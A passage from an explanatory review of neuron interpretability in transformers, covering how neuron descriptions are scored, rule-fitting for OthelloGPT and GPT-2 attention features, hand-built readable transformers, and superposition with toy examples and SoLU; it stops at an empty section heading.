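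If the test uses only text that strongly activates the neuron, it contains only the 100 tokens on which the neuron fires. Description B is right on all 100 and description A on 80, so B scores higher, even though the neuron doesn't fire on nine in ten of the tokens B covers.

Adding some random text doesn't fix this. On the 100 firing tokens plus 100 random ones, B wrongly predicts firing on only about nine of the random tokens. The correlation is then about 0.91 for B and 0.81 for A, the reverse of their order on the full text. OpenAI's top-and-random scoring for GPT-2 XL has the same design.

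### Which scores pass basic checks

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* turns this kind of example into a general test. Oikarinen and colleagues show that 19 published ways of evaluating descriptions share one form. Each computes a score from two lists of numbers. One list gives the unit's activation on each input, and the other records whether the description is true of that input. The methods differ in how they compute the score, who or what decides whether the description is true, whether an input is a token or a whole passage, and whether they use text or images.

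The researchers then damage a correct description in two ways. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of the cases where the description is true, which makes it too narrow. The extra labels test adds random cases until the description is true twice as often, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. The researchers ran them on real units in eight settings, covering vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of neurons in every version.

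Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC. Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages. IoU (intersection over union) divides the number of inputs in both sets by the number in at least one. It always ranks descriptions in the same order as F1. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves. The table gives results for real units.

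| Score | Fell after deleting labels | Fell after adding labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no |
| Correlation on top-and-random samples | 88% | 60% | no |

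Most failures come from rare concepts. In the simulations, every score except recall could detect extra labels for neurons that fire on more than 10% of inputs. For neurons that fire less often, the change in accuracy and several other scores shrinks towards zero because the inputs on which they don't fire far outnumber the rest.

These results are also relevant to the studies of language-model neurons. The share of correct answers in detection and fuzzing is the same as balanced accuracy when there are equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so both tests will tend to score broad descriptions of rarely firing units too highly. PRISM's score has the opposite bias. When the researchers deleted half the labels, a score of the same type fell for only 53% of units.

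Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests is a minimum requirement. They also compared the scores on units whose correct description is known, such as the last-layer neurons of image classifiers, each of which stands for one class. Correlation was the best at ranking correct descriptions above wrong ones, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its score was only 0.66 on top-and-random samples. Neurons in the middle of a network, whose correct descriptions are unknown, may behave differently.

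### Scores that don't need a description

Even a sound score needs a baseline. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for simple rules that do well on published tests without using the description. For each neuron in GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's files first list the five passages that activate it most strongly. A rule that predicts firing on every token of those passages and nowhere else averaged a correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions, which did use the descriptions.

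GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it couldn't have used this trick. But the comparison shows that a low correlation proves little, because someone who can tell active passages from random ones can beat the published result without knowing anything about which tokens matter.

Chen found a similar shortcut in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests of SAE features. In most of the active passages, the strongest activation is exactly in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that judged the descriptions. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. In the few cases where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it, and Chen didn't find that the shortcut changed which features scored best. The shortcut therefore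 makes the scores themselves hard to interpret, but the ranking of features may be fine.

Another useful comparison is with a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In many settings, the features got description scores similar to those from trained transformers. Text has patterns of its own, and a random network preserves some of them. A high average score therefore doesn't show that a unit reflects something the model learned. The study tested SAE features, so neurons would need their own comparison.

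### Paying people to check

Human raters avoid some of these problems, but earlier studies usually showed them only the images that activated a neuron most strongly, which measures only recall. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure the correlation between ratings and activations over all images in a standard test set, but having three people rate every image would cost about $600 per description.

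A small random sample is cheaper, but it often contains no example of a rare concept. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess which images show the concept. They then picked images with a probability that depends on both this guess and the neuron's activation:

$$q_i \propto |\,\bar a_i \, \bar c_i\,|$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ is SigLIP's estimate, each with its average subtracted and the result divided by its spread. A small constant gives every image some chance of being sampled. Images are weighted to correct for the uneven sampling, so one that is ten times as likely to appear as in a random sample counts one tenth as much. Sampling this way cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 30.

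The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which makes a single "yes" unreliable for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of images and raters make independent errors, one "yes" means only a 6% chance that the concept is present. Two "yes" votes raise this to 31%. The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the votes with SigLIP's estimate, which cut the cost by another factor of about five. Together, the two steps reduced the estimated cost of testing 1,000 neuron-description pairs from $108,000 to $720.

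The study compared five methods of describing neurons. The best had an average correlation of only 0.19, and the others averaged 0.12 to 0.16. Two methods built on large language models did no better overall than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the language-model methods rely too much on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific.

All of this concerns vision neurons, half of them from a vision transformer and none from a language model. The sampling method should work for text if a small language model can make the initial guesses, though the study didn't test this.

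### Choosing the inputs in advance

Natural text can also make it hard to tell whether a neuron that fires on `for` loops in Python code is responding to the loop, the word "for", or something that often appears nearby. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, generates prompts that separate these possibilities. Set A contains real loops, set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment, string or name, and set C contains ordinary code. Variable names, nesting and length vary in all three sets at rates measured in public Python files.

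Set C provides the usual average $\mu_0$ and spread $\sigma_0$ of each neuron at a given kind of position. These turn an activation $x$ into a standard unit, and the neuron's profile is the difference between the averages of sets A and B:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}, \qquad \text{profile} = \bar z_A - \bar z_B$$

For example, a neuron that averages 3 on loops and 2 on other uses of the word, with a usual spread of 0.5, has a profile of 2. A neuron that responds to the word regardless of context has a profile near zero.

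Wilam generates the whole collection of prompts twice to see how much the results vary by chance. On OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for writing code, the two versions agreed closely, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986 across 188 Python constructs and built-in names. In one of the method's nine checks, Wilam shuffles prompts between sets A and B. The real profiles were typically about ten times as large as those from the shuffled sets.

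For each construct, Wilam then picked the 5% of neurons with the largest profiles. The sets for `for` in a loop and `for` in a list comprehension (a one-line way of building a list) overlapped by about 25%, compared with 5% expected by chance and 87% between two versions of the same test. So a description such as "responds to the word `for`" would miss most of what distinguishes these neurons.

Removing the selected neurons also raised the model's loss at positions where Python's grammar fixes the next token, by a median of 0.40 more than removing the same number of random neurons did. But the selected neurons were 5% of the model's total, or more than 7,000, so the experiment doesn't show what any one of them does.

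The method must start from a named concept, and it can't reveal what else makes a neuron fire. Its results also depend on the mixture of prompts. Changing the proportions of the other factors moved the profiles more than twice as far as generating new prompts did. For eight kinds of statement, including `for` loops, the surrounding code in sets A and B differed more than Wilam intended. So far the evidence covers one model and one programming language.

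### Judging a description

For a reader who meets a description of a neuron, with or without a score, these studies suggest some practical rules:

1. Check what counts as firing. A description of the strongest activations may be useful, but it should be presented as one.
2. Look for held-out text from at least two different sources, such as web pages and novels. A second sample from the same source can repeat the same illusion.
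3. Make sure that the test includes inputs chosen because they fit the description, as well as inputs chosen because the neuron fires. Without the former, nobody will notice that a description is too broad.
4. Prefer F1, AUPRC or correlation on a representative sample. If the sample favours strong activations, the score should correct for this, as the crowdsourced study does. Precision and recall are worth reporting separately because they show which way a description errs.
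5. Try near misses, such as opposites, the same word in another role, or a different word in the same position. One "on Google" is more informative about the weekday neuron than another hundred Wednesdays.
6. Compare the score with that of a description taken from another neuron and with the best rule that ignores descriptions. A score of 0.8 means little if the rule gets 0.9.
7. Treat any claim about what the neuron does to the output as a separate claim. It needs an intervention, with a random group of neurons for comparison.

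## Fitting rules and programs to neurons

A description of a neuron in a language model can fail because nobody thought of the right concept. This is less likely with board games, because a short list of facts about the board determines which moves are legal. A computer can therefore search through possible rules and count how many neurons match one.

### Decision trees for an Othello model

In Othello, a player puts a piece on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's pieces lies between it and another of the player's own, and the enclosed pieces then become the player's. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million weights, trained on lists of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. Over 99% of its predictions are right. Its input never includes the board, but earlier studies found that its residual stream contains the state of every square,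 recorded as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move.

Facts about the game give researchers ready-made terms for describing neurons in OthelloGPT. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes each position with 320 yes-or-no features. 192 of them record whether each of the 64 squares is "mine", "theirs" or "empty", 64 record which square was just played, and 64 record which pieces that move flipped.

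The researchers fitted a regression tree to each neuron, using 6,000 games. The fitting procedure finds the feature that best separates high activations from low ones, splits the positions by that feature, and repeats this within each part, up to four times in a row. A finished tree sorts positions into at most 16 groups and predicts the average activation of each group. Its score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}$$

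where $a_i$ is the neuron's real activation, $\hat a_i$ the tree's prediction and $\bar a$ the average activation. A perfect tree scores 1, and a tree that always predicts the average scores 0.

The researchers turn a tree into a rule by dividing its groups into those with high and low predicted activations and joining the paths to the high ones with OR. Suppose one path requires that C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is not theirs and E2 is not empty. A square can only be empty, mine or theirs, so the last two conditions mean that E2 is mine. The path becomes "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", which describes positions where a move to C0 captures the piece on D1 along a diagonal. A computer can check such a rule on any position, as it can check the Python predicates that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write for weights.

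The study builds on rules that researchers had found by hand. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) found that neuron 421 in layer 1 (the layers are numbered from 0 to 7) shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is wrong in Othello. The neuron also fires when B4 or C4 holds a "mine" piece that the move didn't capture, and later layers have to correct the error. A description of a neuron has to include such mistakes, so a correct Othello rule would have described this neuron less accurately.

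### How many neurons fit

In layer 5, trees scored above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). A score of 0.7 implies a correlation of at least 0.84 between predicted and real activations, whereas GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons averaged 0.15. Up to 30% of the variation in these 913 neurons' activations is still unexplained, so many of them follow a rule only approximately.

The researchers compared the trees with two other methods. Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, predicts the activation as a weighted sum of a few board features. RIPPER learns a list of if-then rules that predict whether the neuron is on or off. Lasso had lower R² scores than the regression trees, and RIPPER had lower F1 scores than trees trained on the same on-or-off task.

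Lasso is at a disadvantage because a weighted sum can't express AND. For example, if a neuron outputs 1 when three independent conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, and each condition is true half the time, the best weighted sum gets an R² of only 0.43, while a tree with three splits gets 1. The advantage of trees therefore suggests that many of the neurons respond to combinations of squares, as the game's rules would require.

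The researchers also replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, across several layers at once. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, and the KL divergence from its original predictions stayed low. When they instead removed these neurons or set them to their average values, performance dropped sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. So the trees capture most of what these neurons contribute to the model's predictions, although the rest of the network still ran as usual.

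### Removing the neurons behind one pattern

A more specific test checks whether neurons whose rules match a pattern matter for that pattern in particular. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose two three-square patterns that each make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly made one the target and the other the control. They then set to zero all the neurons whose rules matched the target pattern and measured the probability of the move in positions where only one of the two patterns was present.

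| Change in the move's probability | Target, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Target, 48 outer squares | Control, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

On the outer squares, the most severe drops were about ten times as common for the target pattern as for the control. The researchers chose these squares after seeing weaker results near the centre, so the fourfold difference over all 60 squares is more reliable.

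The average drops are large, since ten equally likely legal moves would each have a probability of about 0.1. But in roughly two thirds of target cases on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so other parts of the model evidently support the same move. The move also usually stayed more likely than any illegal one, and accuracy on the outer squares fell only from 99.995% to 99.8%.

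Lin and colleagues had removed such neurons one at a time and found smaller effects. They identified 610 neurons that each detect a set of patterns that make one particular move legal, with an F1 above 0.99 over 60,000 positions. Removing one of them in layers 3 to 6 lowered the move's probability by 1.5% on average, while removing one in layer 7 raised it by 15%. Neurons in different layers can therefore fire on the same kind of pattern but have opposite effects. The decision-tree study found a similar split among the four neurons that best tracked whether the piece on G2 had just been flipped. Two of them mark G2 as "theirs" in the residual stream, and the other two do something else related to G2.

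### What the other neurons may be doing

More than half of the neurons in layer 5 have no good tree. Some may follow rules that are too long for these trees to represent. For example, a move that captures three pieces in a line depends on five squares, but a path in these trees can check at most four. Lack of data is a less likely reason, since on-or-off trees trained on 30,000 games did only slightly better than those trained on 6,000.

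Other neurons may respond to something that the 320 features don't cover. Lin and colleagues found "clock" neurons, which fire according to how many moves have been played. The move number is useful because corners and edges are more often legal late in the game. "Fires after about move 40" would be a readable description, but the features don't include the move number, and a tree that checks four squares can only estimate it.

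A third possibility is superposition. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained transcoders on a model of 6×6 Othello and fitted decision trees to the transcoders' features instead of to neurons. In layer 0, 58.1% of the features had an F1 above 0.99. Zhang concludes that polysemantic neurons are largely responsible for the lower scores in the earlier study. That comparison is weak because the two studies used different models and metrics, and F1 ignores the size of an activation. In layer 5, only 1.8% of features had an F1 above 0.99, so separating mixed concepts didn't make the deeper layers easy to describe. Zhang also estimates that hand-made board features are inadequate for 13% to 20% of the transcoder features.

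Finally, the neurons that seem to follow rules may not be enough to perform the computation by themselves. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, assigned neurons to rules about which pieces a move flips. For each move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set the others to their average values. In the early layers, the model tracked flipped pieces no better than with every MLP neuron set to its average. It did better in later layers, but the method also kept many neurons there. Maar tested only one narrow family of rules and warns that the code may contain a bug. Still, the result is a reason not to extend the findings from layers 5 and 6 to the whole model.

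### Neurons that follow a formula

Some neurons compute a quantity that mathematicians already use. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a transformer trained on elliptic curves, a family of equations that number theorists classify by rank, a measure of how many rational solutions an equation has. For each prime $p$, the model receives a number $a_p$ that depends on how many solutions the equation has in arithmetic modulo $p$. Mathematicians estimate the rank with a weighted sum of these numbers, in which $a_p$ has the weight

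$$w_p = \frac{\log p}{p \, \log B}$$

and $B$ is a constant. The researchers used regression to find how strongly each neuron's input to its activation function depends on each $a_p$. For three of the five neurons that best detected curves of rank zero, the coefficients followed the formula's weights with a rank correlation of at least 0.997.

This number is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because rank correlation compares only the order of the weights, and any coefficients that shrink steadily as the primes grow would score nearly as high. For neuron 99, however, the weights themselves nearly match the formula at the 15 primes where they are largest. A one-line formula therefore describes well *what* this neuron computes, which most descriptions of language neurons are not meant to do.

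Some evidence suggests that language models have similar neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* found a small set of neurons that matter for basic arithmetic. Each responds to a pattern in the input numbers and promotes the matching answers. Arithmetic, like Othello, has an obvious vocabulary for describing such patterns.

### Rules for attention features in GPT-2

Ordinary text has no equivalent of the 320 board features, so Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, take the terms for their rules from sparse autoencoders. Their rules describe features learned from the outputs of GPT-2 Small's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, so the results don't directly concern neurons.

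The rules come in three types:

- *Skip-gram rules* say that one thing earlier in the text and another at the current position together activate a feature. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- *Absence rules* say that something earlier in the text suppresses the feature. "Montreal" followed later by "speaks" should not promote "English".
- *Counting rules* depend on how often something has appeared. One feature tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times.

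The researchers read candidate rules from the weights. Let $d_k$ be the direction in the residual stream that stands for input feature $k$, and let $u$ be the reading vector of the output feature they want to describe. For a head with weight matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, they compute

$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u, \qquad \text{attention}(q, k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k$$

The value score measures how much feature $k$, at an earlier position, raises the output feature if the head attends to $k$. The attention score measures how strongly feature $q$, at the current position, makes the head attend to $k$. If both scores are positive, $q$ and $k$ form a skip-gram rule. One feature in the first layer is active mainly on "then" after an earlier "If". This pair has a value score of 0.139 and an attention score of 0.132.

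An absence rule needs a distractor, a token that draws more attention than $k$ but has a negative value score. Another first-layer feature fires on "com" after "://", at the end of web addresses, unless "twitter" has also appeared. The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, so it barely lowers the feature's activation directly. But a head's total attention is fixed, so attention to "twitter" reduces attention to "://".

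Someone reading only the passages that activate this feature most strongly would describe it as "the end of a web address" and miss the exception. Such exceptions are common. The researchers found a distractor for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer and for most features overall. To check that distractors have a causal effect, they added the distracting word to the start of passages that activated a first-layer feature. Each added copy lowered the feature's activation further.

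Most features needed around 100 skip-gram rules for a good description, and features in later layers needed more rules and still fitted worse. Even the good fits may overstate the rules' accuracy, because the researchers tested the rules only on the strongest activations and on random passages where the feature was inactive. They acknowledge that these random passages rarely include near misses.

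Whether 100 rules count as a short description depends on how much they have in common. For one feature, the rules pair words like "vehicle" and "truck" with later words like "sober", "cruise" and "seat". A person could shorten this to "car-related words after a mention of a vehicle", but this would lose the precision that made rules attractive. The rules are easiest to read in the first layer, where each input feature corresponds to a token. In later layers, the rules are made of features that need descriptions of their own.

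### Transformers with readable neurons by design

Researchers can start with rules and build a model from them, rather than search a trained model for rules. The idea dates back to the first neural networks in 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts set every connection of small networks by hand so that the networks computed logical functions.

Two projects from 2023 built transformers that correspond to readable programs. Tracr, by Lindner and colleagues, compiles programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP steps. Transformer Programs, by Friedman, Wettig and Chen, instead trains a transformer under constraints that let researchers convert the result into readable code.

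More recently, language models have begun to write the weights themselves. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a small transformer and 17 tasks and forbade any training. One task was to find the smallest prime factor of a number below 100,000. The resulting model has one neuron for each of the 65 primes up to 316, which is enough because any non-prime number in this range has a factor that small. It works in four steps:

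1. An attention head combines the digits of the input into a single number $n$.
2. The neuron for each prime $p$ receives $n/p$ and fires only if this is a whole number.
3. The model subtracts the signals of smaller primes, which silences every neuron except the one for the smallest factor.
4. The remaining neuron writes the digits of its prime. If no neuron fired, $n$ is itself prime, and the model copies it.

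For 3,127, the neurons for 53 and 59 fire, and the model answers 53. The activation function in step 2 is

$$f(u) = \text{ReLU}\left(1 + 10^4 (\cos 2\pi u - 1)\right), \qquad u = n/p$$

which equals 1 when $u$ is a whole number. If $p$ doesn't divide $n$, then $u$ is at least 1/313 away from a whole number, the expression inside the ReLU is about −1 or lower, and the neuron outputs zero. Each neuron has an exact description, "fires if $n$ is divisible by 53", for every input the model accepts. It helps that the model's author could choose a special activation function for the task, which ordinary training can't do.

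Opus did two runs on each of the 13 algorithmic tasks, and all 26 reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. To test readability, Mehta and colleagues had Opus describe each finished model in at most 200 words, then asked a fresh session to rebuild it from the description. The rebuilt models also reached 100% accuracy, but so did models built without a description, so accuracy reveals little about whether the descriptions helped. The models' sizes show that the descriptions did convey how the originals worked. Rebuilt models had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while those built without a description had 2,043 times as many.

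The same approach did worse on language. A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative needed a neuron for each of 1,515 handwritten word patterns, plus a crude rule for negation. When judging whether two sentences were paraphrases, Opus's models did worse than a model that always gives the most common answer. Recognizing handwritten digits is also hard to reduce to a program. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), networks written by the language model Astra classified about 49% of digits correctly, while a trained network of the same design reached 96.7%.

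These models prove that a transformer with fully readable neurons can solve some tasks perfectly. They aren't evidence that ordinary training produces such neurons, because their designers chose the solution in advance. On tasks with no known short program, the readable versions have so far performed much worse than trained networks.

Readable neurons can also work inside an ordinary model. Farazi, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Kolpona*, overwrote little-used neurons in Qwen3.5-4B, a pretrained model with gated neurons, to fix its bad habits when writing Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They computed each gate vector directly, without training:

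$$w_{\text{gate}} = \gamma\,(\bar x_{\text{habit}} - \bar x_{\text{ordinary}} - \tau b)$$

One average is of the MLP's input where the habit starts, and the other is of its input at ordinary positions. The reading along $b$ is nearly constant, so $\tau$ sets a threshold, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The neuron's other reading vector picks up a signal already in the model, such as how the task describes the chip's reset, and its writing vector makes chosen tokens more or less likely. Sixteen such neurons raised the share of Verilog problems the model solved on its first attempt from 31.7% to 55.4%.

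Each of these neurons has a short description because someone designed it to do one job. Its 7,680 weights come from averages over the residual stream, so each weight is just one coordinate of a direction and has no short description of its own.

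## Why neurons mix concepts, in theory and in training experiments

Researchers can build a transformer in which every neuron has one function, but ordinary training rarely produces such a model. The usual explanation is superposition, the sharing of neurons between concepts. A tiny network with known concepts shows how this sharing works, and experiments that let only a few neurons fire at a time show the drawbacks of preventing it.

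### Three concepts in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of concepts through a layer with too few neurons and then restore the list. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

where $x$ lists how strongly each concept is present, from 0 to 1, $h$ holds the neurons' activations, and $x'$ is the restored list. Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores one concept. The constants $b$ are zero in the example below.

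Suppose the concepts are chess, cooking and tax law, and the layer has two neurons. The three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, so the network spaces them 120 degrees apart:

| Concept | Weight to neuron 1 | Weight to neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To restore a concept, the network multiplies the two activations by that concept's weights and adds the products. The ReLU then replaces a negative sum with zero.

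| Text is about | Activations | Readings (chess, cooking, tax law) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Chess and cooking | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Chess, with cooking at 0.4 | 0.8, 0.35 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single concept is recovered exactly. Two equally strong concepts are each recovered at half strength, and a weak concept can be lost if another is strong. Three equally strong concepts cancel out, giving the same activations as no concepts at all. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as the three concepts. Adding equal amounts of all three doesn't change the activations, so a medium salmon gets the same two activations as a dark red.

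### Why rare concepts make sharing worthwhile

The network makes mistakes only when concepts coincide, which rare concepts seldom do. Suppose each concept is either absent or fully present, with probability $p$, independently of the others. The expected squared error is

$$3p^2(1-p) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + p^3 \cdot 3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$$

where the first term covers texts with two concepts and the second covers texts with all three. The alternative is to give chess and cooking a neuron each and ignore tax law, which costs $p$. If $p$ is 0.01, sharing has an expected error of 0.00015 and ignoring tax law has one of 0.01, about 66 times as much. If $p$ is 0.5, sharing is slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.5. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, make the same comparison for two concepts on one neuron, one stored as positive values and the other as negative.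 There, sharing costs $2p^2$, so it wins whenever $p$ is below one half.

This requires the ReLU. Without it, a text about chess would produce false readings of −0.5 for cooking and tax law. The expected error would be about $1.5p$, and ignoring one concept would make it smaller.

The trained networks behaved as this arithmetic suggests. When concepts were common, the networks stored the most important ones and dropped the rest. As concepts became rarer, the networks stored more of them, first as pairs of opposite directions, then as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model. But real text does contain many rare concepts, and a language model may store facts about a person whose name appears less than once in a million tokens.

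Larger layers can represent many more concepts than the example suggests. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, a layer of $d$ neurons can identify with high probability which of $n$ concepts are present, even if $n$ is much larger than $d$. Up to the order of $d / \log n$ concepts can be present at once.

This arrangement makes single neurons hard to describe. Neuron 1 in the example can be described exactly as "the strength of chess, minus half the combined strength of cooking and tax law", but this is short only because there are three concepts. Even here, an activation of 0.5 could mean a text partly about chess or one fully about both chess and cooking. With hundreds of concepts on a neuron, the description becomes a long list, and there may be no common theme to shorten it. In the toy experiments, networks tended to keep concepts that occurred together at right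 angles and to let concepts interfere if they never occurred together, so chess would be more likely to interfere with tax law than with checkmate.

### What pulls concepts back towards neurons

The two neurons in the example have no activation function of their own. Rotating all three directions by the same angle would change the weights but leave the output exactly the same, so lining chess up with neuron 1 has no advantage. The same applies to residual channels, which also have no activation function of their own.

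An activation function that acts on each neuron separately changes this. Suppose a layer has two neurons with a ReLU and represents only two concepts, chess and cooking. If each concept has its own neuron, the ReLU loses no information. If the directions are rotated by 45 degrees, chess becomes (0.71, 0.71) and cooking becomes (−0.71, 0.71). A text about both then gives activations of 0 and 1.41. A text with twice as much cooking and no chess gives −1.41 and 1.41, which the ReLU turns into 0 and 1.41, the same output as for the first text.

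Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so two activation patterns are at right angles only if no neuron is active in both. Concepts that must not interfere at all therefore need separate neurons. Elhage and colleagues call the set of neuron directions in such a layer a privileged basis. Such a basis makes concepts more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

They tested this by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with ten concepts and five neurons. When concepts were common, each neuron represented one. As concepts became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks had neurons of both kinds. This network made little use of its hidden ReLU, so the researchers also trained one on a task that requires it, computing the absolute values of 100 inputs with 40 neurons. An exact solution needs two neurons per input, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$.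 Inputs shared neurons once they were rare enough, though the most important inputs tended to get neurons of their own.

Many neurons in that network had a large weight for one primary concept and smaller weights for several others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from the primary concept, while its weaker ones come from a mixture of concepts. This would explain why descriptions of language-model neurons often fit the strongest activations but fit poorly over the full range.

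### Interference weights

Superposition also affects weights. In the triangle, storing and restoring together amount to one weight from each concept to each restored concept:

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The ones copy each concept, which is the network's job. The other entries have effects such as making chess suppress tax law, which serve no purpose and arise only because the concepts share neurons. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these entries interference weights and defines the term in more than one way. An interference weight can be the difference between the actual weight and an ideal one, or a weight whose removal doesn't make the loss worse.

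When the researchers trained two toy networks from different random starting points, the real weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, with 128 concepts in 16 dimensions, many interference weights were as large as real ones, so dropping the small weights would not separate the two kinds. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared ways of ranking the weights in such a toy network, keeping the top ones and setting the rest to zero. With the best ranking, the trimmed network had a lower loss than the original, so some of the original's interference weights were raising the loss.

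These are weights between concepts, which researchers have to calculate, not the numbers stored in the model. A stored weight can serve several of these connections at once. In one example from Olah and colleagues, a neuron represents one concept with positive values and another with negative values, and the next layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 does this, so any description of it must mention both concepts. If a neuron mixes hundreds of concepts, every weight into and out of it is similarly hard to describe, and some of what the weight does may be interference that has no sensible description. This plausibly explains why weights in dense models are so hard to describe, though Olah and colleagues present their note as preliminary and deserving low confidence.

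### Other reasons for mixing

As Barez and colleagues point out, superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons don't prove it. Shi and colleagues describe two other possible causes of polysemantic neurons. Concepts may be at right angles to each other but not line up with the neurons, as in the 45-degree rotation. Or the random starting weights may put two concepts on one neuron, and training may leave them there even though other neurons are free.

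If the mixing is an accident, a training method that gives each concept its own neuron should do little harm to the model, even without extra neurons. Separating the concepts should either make the model worse or require more neurons if the mixing comes from superposition.

### SoLU, an early attempt

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried an activation function that makes neurons compete. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used

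$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \times \text{softmax}(x)$$

where $x$ lists the inputs to all neurons in a layer. Softmax gives each neuron a share of a total of 1, and larger inputs get disproportionately larger shares. Inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 stay roughly the same, while inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1 shrink to 0.25 each. A concept on one neuron passes through almost unchanged, but a concept spread over four neurons loses most of its strength.

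With this change alone, models performed like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller, as superposition would predict. When the researchers then added layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, the loss in performance disappeared.

Raters spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at the passages that activated it most strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% of ordinary neurons. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion weights, the figures were 42% and 33%.

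Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU might hide some of the mixing instead of removing it. SoLU shrinks a concept that is spread over many neurons, but the normalisation can enlarge it again when no single neuron dominates. One of the researchers checked this by sorting about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The raters could not have noticed this because they saw only strong activations from before normalisation. In a note added to the paper later, the researchers wrote that the strongest activations are probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models.

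### A transformer with eight active neurons per layer

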